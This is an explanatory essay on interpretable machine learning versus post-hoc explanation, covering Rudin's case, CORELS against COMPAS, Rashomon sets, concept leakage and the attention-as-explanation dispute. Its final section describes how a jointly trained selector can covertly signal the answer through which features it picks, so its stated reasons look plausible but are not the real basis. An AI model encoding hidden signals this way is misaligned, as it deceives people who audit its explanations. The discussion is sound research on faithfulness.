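# Inherently interpretable models versus post-hoc explanation: what failed interpretable architectures show

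## What is the difference between an interpretable model and an explained black box?

A machine learning model is a calculation that a computer has fitted to past cases to make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and chatbots run on very large ones fitted to text. Interpretability researchers study how people can understand these models, and they take two broad approaches. Some constrain a model when they build it, so that people can see from the model itself how it reaches its outputs. Others train whatever model predicts best and then explain it with a separate method. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call these approaches intrinsic and post-hoc in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that high-stakes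 decisions should rest on models people can read. Her argument raises the question of whether people can actually read the models designed to be readable.

### One loan, decided two ways

Suppose a bank uses a three-line score to predict which applicants will fail to repay, and it refuses anyone with 4 points or more.

| Question about the applicant | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months? | 3 |
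| Debts above 40% of yearly income? | 2 |
| Oldest account less than two years old? | 1 |

Ana has one missed payment on file, debts worth 45% of her income and an account she opened six years ago. She scores 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and the bank refuses her. With the table in front of her, she can redo the sum. If the bank's file is wrong and she paid on time, her score is 2 and she should get the loan. If the file is right, she can still qualify by paying her debts down to 40% of her income, which leaves her with 3 points. She can see that her postcode does not count. She can also work out the bank's whole policy, because three yes-or-no questions allow only eight kinds of applicant. The bank refuses people who missed a payment and also have heavy debts, a short history or both.

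*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a real five-line score for sleep apnoea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more if it is at least 40, and loses 6 for being female. A total above 1 counts as a positive screen.

Now suppose the bank replaces the table with a neural network that takes forty numbers from Ana's file. The network's output is also a refusal, and the bank's letter lists the "most important features": recent missed payment, level of debt, and length of credit history. The table used the same three items, but Ana can check far less with this list. She can still confirm that the entries in her file are correct. The list gives no amounts, so she cannot tell whether correcting the missed payment would reverse the decision or how much debt she would have to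 repay. It also does not show whether her six years of history counted for or against her. Her postcode may have changed the decision without being in the top three. And because a second piece of software produced the list, she has to trust the bank that it matches what the network computed.

Rudin and colleagues make a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network's output depends on. They compare these maps to an estate agent who says a house's price is based on its roof and back yard but never explains how either affected the price.

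Lists like Ana's exist partly for legal reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, that this duty holds even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that did not change the Act. The messages consumers get can be puzzling. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who is praised for using little of their available credit and also warned that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Without the calculation behind the score, that person can't tell whether to use more credit or less.

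### Black boxes, legibility and faithfulness

A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or one whose workings its owner keeps secret. Rudin treats these as separate problems, and a model can have one without the other. If the bank kept its three-line table secret, the table would be a black box to Ana even though it is easy to follow. Rudin suspects that COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but not especially complicated. If so, publishing it would solve the problem. The neural network would stay just as hard to follow even if every number in it were published.

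An inherently interpretable model is built under constraints that let people see from the model itself how it reaches its outputs. The bank's table, for example, could contain only a few yes-or-no questions with small whole-number points. Rudin concedes that no single constraint works for every problem. Using few inputs makes a loan model easier to understand because each input means something, but using only a handful of pixels would not make an image model easier to understand.

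A post-hoc explanation is a separate method's account of how an already trained model behaves. Ana's list is one example. Another common form is the counterfactual, such as "with $5,000 less debt you would have qualified".

A part of a model is legible if a person can read it and understand what it stands for and what it does. The second line of the table is legible because Ana knows that it stands for debts above 40% of income and that it adds 2 points. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include both requirements in their definition of a "concept". A concept pairs a quantity the model uses in its computation with a description that people see, but nothing guarantees that the description fits the quantity.

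An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the computation that produced the output. The points table is faithful because it is that computation. Ana's list may or may not be. Suppose the network relies mainly on postcode, and people in certain postcodes also tend to carry heavy debts. A simple second model, fitted to the network's decisions, could then reproduce most of them from debt alone, and an explanation based on it would give debt as the reason. Ana and the bank would both believe this false explanation. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness must be separated from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Checking faithfulness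 requires experiments on the model.

### The parts of a neural network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number fixed during training, called a weight, and adds up the results. A neuron in the bank's network might have a weight of 2 on missed payments, 4 on debt as a share of income and −0.5 on the age of the oldest account in years. For Ana, the total is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.8. A rule called the activation function then adjusts the total, and the result is the neuron's activation. One common activation function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so Ana's activation is 0.8. For someone with the same file but a ten-year-old account, the total would be −1.2 and the activation would be zero.

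A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side, and each layer passes its activations to the next as inputs. Networks with many layers are called deep. If the bank's network has forty inputs and two layers of a hundred neurons, it contains 14,100 weights, which is tiny by current standards but far more than anyone can hold in mind. The hundred activations in its second layer are its latent representation of Ana, the list of numbers the network turns her file into before it makes a decision. These numbers have no labels. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report that many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, although researchers had hoped early on that each neuron would stand for one thing.

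A final weighted sum turns the latent representation into an output score, called a logit. In the bank's network, a logit above zero means refusal. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities: a logit of 0 becomes 50%, and a logit of 2 becomes about 88%. A model that chooses among many answers computes one logit for each.

Language models use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a list of numbers. In every layer two components update that list. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as a plain addition:

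new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward component, made of neurons like those in the bank's network, applies the same calculation separately at each position. After the final layer, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits determine its prediction of the next token.

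Rai and colleagues use a toy language model to illustrate how the parts combine. The input text mentions a Mr Dursley and later ends at "Mr D". The software splits his name into "D", "urs" and "ley". Attention components consist of several heads working in parallel. One head stores, at the position of "urs", the information that "D" came just before it. A second head, at the final "D", uses that information to find the match and raises the logit for "urs". Researchers use the term "circuit" for a small set of parts and connections that performs a particular task.

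### Probes and ablations

Researchers in this field often use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's latent representations to predict some property of the input. The bank's auditors might record the hundred second-layer activations for thousands of applicants and train a probe to predict from them whether each applicant lives in a poor district. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information but may not use it. Madsen and colleagues point out that this is true even when the probe is perfectly accurate, and Sharkey and colleagues advise treating probe results only as hypotheses.

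Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a piece of information. Researchers switch off part of the model, or fix its value, and see what changes. The auditors could replace the activations that the probe uses with their average over all applicants, then rerun the loan decisions. If many decisions change, those activations mattered, although they may have carried other information besides the district. If none change, the network probably encoded the district but didn't use it. This isn't certain, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing one. An ablation can also push the network into a state that never occurred in training, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

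### Three things people call an interpretable model

The oldest kind of interpretable model is small enough for a person to read in full. Examples include points-based scores, short decision trees and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input. The claim for these models is that people can see the entire calculation, from the inputs to the answer.

The claim to interpretability is narrower for deep networks with one readable layer. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores. A prototype network classifies images, and its readable quantities are similarities to stored patches of training images. Suppose the bank builds a concept bottleneck model that takes Ana's raw bank statements, scores three concepts between 0 and 1, and applies the old points to them. It gives her 1.0 for "missed payment", 0.4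 for "heavy debt" and 0.3 for "short history". Her total is 3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 4.1, and the bank refuses her. She can redo that sum as easily as before. But the 0.3 is odd for someone with a six-year-old account, and the layers that produced it are a black box. Without it, she would have had 3.8 points and got the loan. Calling this model interpretable therefore means claiming that the decision passes through the named scores and that the scores mean what their names suggest. Gao and colleagues use the first part of that claim to test whether a design is intrinsically interpretable, requiring that changes to the readable parts directly change the output. They also count hybrids, in which some information bypasses the readable layer to protect accuracy, though less can be claimed for those.

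Some researchers instead redesign deep networks so that they are easier to take apart. They may allow only a few neurons to be active at once, remove most of the connections, or split the network into modules that each handle some of the inputs. Ana could not read anything off such a network, but the design is meant to give specialists cleaner parts to study. Sharkey and colleagues stress that the specialists still have to work out what each part does and test whether they are right.

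Because the claims differ, different evidence would refute them. The unreadable early layers of a concept bottleneck model don't count against it, since nobody promised that they would be readable. Madsen and colleagues likewise claim a guarantee for their language model only about specified questions, not about every neuron. An interpretable architecture fails when a test refutes the specific claim made about its readability, however well it predicts. If auditors altered only the address on Ana's statements and her "short history" score fell to zero, the bank's concept model would have failed, even if it forecast defaults better than any rival. The three-line table could forecast defaults badly and still be as readable as promised.

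Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example is attention, in which each head gives every earlier token a weight. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered to a model's answer, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

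## What did the case for inherently interpretable models claim?

Rudin argued that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, and that interpretable models can usually be used instead. Her argument can be summarized as six premises and a conclusion.

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model. If it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. So any explanation that people need alongside a black box is wrong somewhere.
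2. Even where the explanation gives the same output, it may use different inputs from the black box, or leave out so much that it explains nothing.
3. People therefore cannot rely on the explanation, or on a black box that they know only through it.
4. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, and that explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself.
5. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income, an interpretable model can usually predict about as well as a black box.
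6. Interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but in high-stakes decisions a flawed or overcomplicated model costs more.

Conclusion: high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than on explained black boxes.

The case against post-hoc explanations is separate from the case for interpretable models. Explanations could be unreliable even if nothing better existed, and a model built to be readable could turn out less accurate or less readable than its builders hoped.

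### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. If a bank used such a model to explain its neural network's decisions on 1,000 applicants, the explanations for 100 of them would give reasons for a decision the network didn't make. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

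That conclusion is a little premature. The bank has both models, so it can run them on Ana's file and see whether they agree. It can easily find the 100 cases where they disagree, even if it then has no explanation to give those applicants. The 900 cases where they agree are a worse problem, because both models may refuse someone for different reasons, and comparing their decisions would not reveal it.

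Rudin's example of this is from criminal justice, where most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a model that imitates the predictions could depend on race even though the original does not. She thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather people called imitating models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

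An explanation can also be correct and still tell people almost nothing. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, though one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

The claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere holds for a second model that imitates the whole black box, but not for narrower statements. "With $5,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of the bank's network, and the bank can check it by changing the debt in Ana's file and running the network again. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) argues that such statements, called counterfactuals, are truthful about the model, though they cover only a small part of its behaviour. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. Several are usually true at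 once, and the most useful is the one the applicant could act on most easily, but the bank doesn't know which that is. Ana may find it easier to save money than to get a job that pays $500 more a week, or the reverse.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years.

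| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| If the person is aged 18–20 and male | Arrest |
| Otherwise, if aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| Otherwise | No arrest |

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first line that fits the person. The list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences. It predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old with three prior offences, but would predict one if that person had a fourth.

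It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. They set λ at 0.005, so a further rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. For each unfinished list, CORELS therefore works out the best score that any way of finishing it could reach, and drops the list if a finished one has already done better. When the search ends, nothing built from the same candidate conditions can beat the winner on the training data. That guarantee matters to Rudin's argument, because a poor result from an ordinary search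 might only mean that the search missed a good list.

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS on ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida. The data cover people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014, and 6,907 of the records were complete. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years, as 46% did. The researchers divided the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested a list learned from the other nine. The ten lists, all close variants of the one above, were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and when they counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge, it was right 66.0% of the time. Both figures had a standard deviation of nearly two points across the ten tests, so the half-point gap is too small to show that either was more accurate. Random forests, support vector machines and several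 other standard methods did no better by any statistically significant margin.

This is good evidence that neither its secrecy nor its more than 130 inputs made COMPAS more accurate in Broward County. It's weaker evidence about black boxes in general, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may be secret rather than complicated. The comparison with random forests is more relevant to her claim. None of these models was very good. Predicting that nobody would face a new charge would have been right 54% of the time.

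The rules weren't fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They favor the rule list because people can see this and argue about it. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. A judge can also see what a short list omits. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

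She also draws on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again, and its most accurate models were simple. Interpretability improves accuracy in a project like that, where the team can revise the data, which a contest on a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

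### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

A few examples can't show that interpretable models will perform as well elsewhere, so Rudin adds a general argument. It is named after the film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name for the common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

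Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. Take a class of models F, and let L(f) be the average error of model f on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every f in F for which

L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong 33% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 34% of the time.

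Suppose that F is a class of complicated models that contains a smaller class of simple ones. If a small change to a model changes its error only slightly, a good complicated model has a neighbourhood of other good models around it. If every complicated model also has a simple one nearby, a large enough neighbourhood must contain a simple model that is also accurate.

Semenova and colleagues give an admittedly artificial example in which 1% of 100,000 complicated models are nearly as good as the best, and 526 of the 100,000, chosen at random, count as the simple ones. The chance that at least one simple model is nearly as good as the best is over 99%. If only 0.1% of the complicated models were that good, the chance would fall to about 41%.

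However, the argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models are well spread, and real simple models aren't a random draw. Points tables may come close to most sensible ways of combining twenty facts about a borrower, but a points table over pixels comes nowhere near a good image classifier, however many good classifiers there are. The strongest guarantee in the paper also depends on how models would perform on the whole population, which nobody can measure. Rudin and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that analysts can use instead. If several different kinds of algorithm all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model. The search may still fail, since finding the best simple model is often a very hard computational problem.

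"Simple" in these theorems also means belonging to a small class of functions. It doesn't mean that a person can understand the model. People can understand a model that is simple in this sense when its inputs are things like age and prior offences, but they may not be able to when its inputs are of other kinds.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, narrows the argument further by tying it to noise. Two people with identical records may later behave differently, so no model can be right about both. This limits how well any model can do, and many models get close to the limit. Rudin counts vision and language as problems without noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. She says that the Rashomon effect may not exist there to the same extent, and acknowledges that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields.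 Her theory therefore explains why a bank may not need a neural network, but gives little reason to expect that a simple model could replace a language model.

### From tables to images

Rudin's 2019 argument extended beyond tabular data. She wanted to show that interpretable models could match black boxes even where a network has to build its own latent representation, and she chose image classification as the test. She started from how people explain visual judgements to each other; for example, an expert identifying a bird points to parts of it and says why they matter.

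Rudin's collaborators had built prototype networks to work in a similar way. These networks compare an image with stored patches, one of which might show the head of a blue jay, and use a weighted sum of the similarities to choose the class. Rudin reported that they were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. She also argued that their explanations were not post-hoc, because the similarities shown to the user determine the prediction.

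Moving from inputs that already mean something to parts that a network has learned for itself is a much larger step than it looks. The final sum is as easy to read as the bank's points table, but each similarity comes out of many layers that nobody can read. A user who sees the throat of one sparrow matched with the throat of another will assume that the network compared what the user sees, such as colour or markings. Rudin's own caption is more cautious, saying that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" with a typical head. Nobody has to guess what "more than three prior offences" refers to in the three rules for predicting arrest. Later tests of prototype networks concern this move to learned parts.

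### Two proposals for the law

Rudin proposed two policies. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to show that no such model exists, and selling a black box when one does could count as false advertising. She conceded that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly, and suggested paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models that anyone could then use. The weaker policy would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An organisation could still put little effort into the interpretable methods and report a poor result, though it would risk public criticism if someone else did better. Either policy would need a rule for what counts as equal performance,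 although CORELS and COMPAS were equal in Broward County by any sensible margin.

The EU's AI Act requires neither an interpretable model nor a report on how well one would have done. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes credit scoring and the administration of justice, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public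 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Rudin had complained that the EU's data protection law asks only for an explanation and leaves it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful.

### What does "interpretable" commit anyone to?

Rudin lets the meaning of "interpretable" vary by domain and places models on a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained, such as a model whose predicted risk must rise with some input. Critics have objected that this makes the term too broad.

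The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished several meanings of interpretability that researchers had conflated, and questioned the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He called a model simulatable if a person can redo its calculation, and decomposable if each of its parts makes sense on its own. The bank's three-line table is both. A linear model with 5,000 named inputs is decomposable, but nobody could redo its calculation in a reasonable time. Sokol and Vogt describe the opposite case, a linear model short enough for anyone to calculate, but whose inputs come from a neural network's latent representation and have no known meaning.

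Rudin replies that accuracy has no single definition either. Researchers use a dozen measures of it and choose the one that suits the problem. That's fair, but they say which measure they used when they report accuracy. Someone who calls a model interpretable should likewise say what people can read in it and what they can conclude from that.

Sokol and Vogt mainly object that people may still form false beliefs about a transparent model. They cite an experiment in which users looked at a drawing of an entire decision tree and had to name its most important feature. The users tended to pick the feature at the top, which isn't necessarily the most important one. Sokol and Vogt add that people who discuss interpretable models usually assume a reader with technical training and knowledge of the field, and Ana may have neither.

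Size is also a problem, because a decision tree with thousands of branches is too large to read even though every branch is visible. Rudin anticipated this with the example of a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having recently missed a payment and missed a large share of earlier ones. The full model runs to many pages, but a single condition that an applicant met is enough to explain why she was refused. It doesn't tell her what would get her the loan, because she may have met other conditions as well.

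Sokol and Vogt argue that picking out the relevant condition blurs the line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation, since separate software could do it after training. They suggest asking where an explanation gets its information. An explanation taken directly from the model's own rules is truthful no matter when it is extracted, while one taken from a second model that imitates the first may not be. This approach keeps most of Rudin's argument but drops the suggestion that an explanation is suspect merely because it comes after training.

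*Against Interpretability*, by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, argues more fundamentally that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as detecting discrimination or justifying a decision, and can often achieve those ends without it. An auditor can compare refusal rates between groups without understanding the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine. He thinks opacity matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or to combine its judgement with a doctor's. One alternative he considers is reliabilism, roughly the view that a good enough track record can justify trust in a system that nobody understands.

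Rudin's best answer to this is a case where the track record misled people. A neural network that read chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in some of the images, which described the X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network can do well in tests at the hospitals that supplied its data and then fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, as would an explained black box.

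## How can a claim of built-in legibility be tested?

The claim that people can read a model combines several claims, and some may be true of a model while others are false. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs separated these claims into five conditions. They wrote the conditions to describe their own language model, Steerling-8B, but the conditions apply to any model built with readable parts.

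### Five conditions

The bank's concept model, which scores concepts such as "heavy debt" and adds up their contributions, can illustrate all five.

1. **Nativeness.** The readable quantities take part in computing the output. The bank's concept scores do, because the model adds them up. The list of important features in Ana's letter does not, because separate software produces it afterwards.
2. **Agreement.** The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a readable quantity. If "heavy debt" contributed 0.5 to Ana's score, setting that contribution to zero should lower the score by 0.5.
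3. **Validity.** Those changes stay within what the model met in training. If the "heavy debt" score always lay between 0 and 1, setting it to 50 reveals little about ordinary decisions.
4. **Interpretation.** The name of each quantity accurately describes what the quantity encodes.
5. **Coverage.** The readable quantities together account for a large enough share of the output, and the builders report what is left over.

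The builders choose how much error to tolerate in agreement and what minimum share to require for coverage, and nobody can test the claim until they have stated both numbers. The definition also applies to a training procedure, so one trained model that happens to meet the conditions is not enough to support the claim.

### An exact sum with a wrong label

Madsen and colleagues write the output of such a model as a sum:

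output score = sum of concept contributions + residual

The residual is the part of the score that the network adds without using any concept. Suppose the bank builds a version of its model with a residual, in which any score above zero means refusal. Ana scores 2.0, with 0.7 from "missed payment", 0.5 from "heavy debt" and 0.8 from the residual. The coverage, or the concepts' share of her score, is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2.0, or 60%.

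If both concept contributions fell to zero, Ana's score would still be 0.8 and the bank would still refuse her, so 60% coverage doesn't show that the model decides mostly for reasons she can read. Coverage is also hard to interpret when contributions partly cancel out. Contributions of 3.0 and −1.8 with the same residual also give 60%, and a negative residual can raise coverage above 100%. Anyone who reports coverage should therefore explain how they treated negative numbers.

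The explanation can be exact even if a label is wrong. When the bank sets the "heavy debt" contribution to zero, Ana's score drops to 1.5, as it must in a model that ends with a sum. But the network may have learned to raise the "heavy debt" score for people in certain postcodes too. Suppose that only 0.2 of Ana's 0.5 "heavy debt" contribution comes from her debts and the other 0.3 from her postcode. If she pays off everything she owes, she will expect a score of 1.5 and get 1.8. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Researchers call this leakage, and it is a common complaint about concept bottleneck models.

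To find this error, the bank has to change the debts and the postcode in Ana's file separately and see which of them moves the concept score. Editing the score itself can't reveal the error, because the score has exactly the effect the sum predicts.

### What happened to attention

The field's habit of testing such claims comes largely from a dispute about attention. The text classifiers in that dispute were older than today's transformers. Most used a recurrent network, which processes a text in order and produces a list of numbers for each word. An attention layer then gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier worked from the weighted average of the lists. Researchers often presented the weights as a heat map over the text and took the darkest words to be the reasons for the classifier's answer. This reading looked safe because the weights were part of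 the computation.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two predictions of the claim that attention weights explain a model's output. The weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving weight to different words should change the output.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word) and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was about 0.44 between attention and gradients and 0.34 between attention and deletion. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, τ between attention and gradients was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. They conceded that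 gradients and deletion aren't true measures of importance either, and that nobody knows how high the agreement should be.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. One review called a film a waste of time, and the network rated it 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. The original heat map highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the rating was still 0.01. For many texts in most of their datasets, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction. They suspected that a few words in these records were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

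Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the attention weights correctly ranked the items that the attention layer itself received. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and reran the final step. Without the rescaling, the average would have shrunk in a way that never happened in training, which could have made the test invalid.

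Some of Serrano and Smith's networks put attention weights on whole sentences. In 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, the answer stayed the same both when they removed the sentence with the highest weight and when they removed a random one instead. Redundancy may explain part of this, because several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal the topic. They then removed items in order of attention weight until the answer changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In every network that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Often they had to remove a large share of the items, including many with tiny weights, so a heat map highlighting only a few words would have left out much of what the decision depended on.

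Their results also suggest a cause. A recurrent network mixes information between positions, so the list of numbers at "waste" also describes the words around it. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words changed their answers after fewer removals, and in networks with no mixing, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did. Jain and Wallace likewise found that agreement on film reviews rose from about 0.44 to 0.67 when the network processed each word separately. The weights therefore met the condition of nativeness but failed on interpretation, because each weight applied to a mixture of words that the heat map labelled with a single word.

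### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text. An average film review had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to keep unchanged, so their success was unsurprising.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed better controls for testing whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. One control forced the weights to be equal and retrained the network. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. The paper dropped the news data because a network that barely needs attention can't show whether attention explains anything. Another control trained the same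 network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably between runs, so finding alternative weights there was less impressive.

Then they trained a second network to copy the first network's outputs while distributing its attention differently. The second network predicted as well as the original on all four remaining datasets, although its attention weights differed less from the original's than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave various sets of attention weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation, and measured how well it performed.

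| Weights given to the simple classifier | F1, diabetes records | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the copying network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they contain real information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that the original network reached its answers because of those words, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses what the probe found.

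The copying network is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. The bank could replace its three-line points table with a written rule that refuses anyone who missed a payment and also has either heavy debts or a short history. The decisions would be identical, but only the table adds points, so the correct explanations would differ. Serrano and Smith's removals don't need this assumption because they change the original model and observe the effect on that same model.

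Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention can offer a plausible account, but their own results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account. Most later assessments are similar or harsher. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cites all three 2019 papers as strong evidence that attention weights do not generally reflect how a model decides, and adds that people still often assume they do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of plausible hypotheses that researchers must test by intervening on the heads.

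The case against attention as explanation is disputed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken. They extracted a component of the weights, which they call efficient attention, that does have a causal role in the output. If they are right, attention contains an explanation, but extracting it takes further computation, so their result doesn't justify reading reasons directly off the heat map.

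### Models that pick a passage and answer from it

As a remedy, Jain and Wallace suggested using text models in which a selector picks out a few words or sentences and a predictor receives only those. It seems that the selected text must then be responsible for the answer, because the predictor has no other information.

A selector's choice of words can itself pass information to the predictor. Suppose the two are trained together on film reviews. The selector could process the whole review, classify it as positive or negative, and then pass on only the first word if it is positive and only the second if it isn't. The predictor would soon learn this code and could answer correctly without using the meaning of either word. If a positive review began with "The", a reader would see that word given as the reason for the rating. With longer selections, the code could be much harder to spot because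 the chosen words might look sensible.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a selector can signal the answer through its choice of features. They let L2X, a method that trains the selector jointly with its predictor, select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel can't reveal which of ten digits an image shows, so the selector must have recognised the digit and signalled it by the pixel's position. Their experiments used synthetic data, handwritten digits and chest X-rays rather than text, but their argument covers any selector trained jointly with its predictor.

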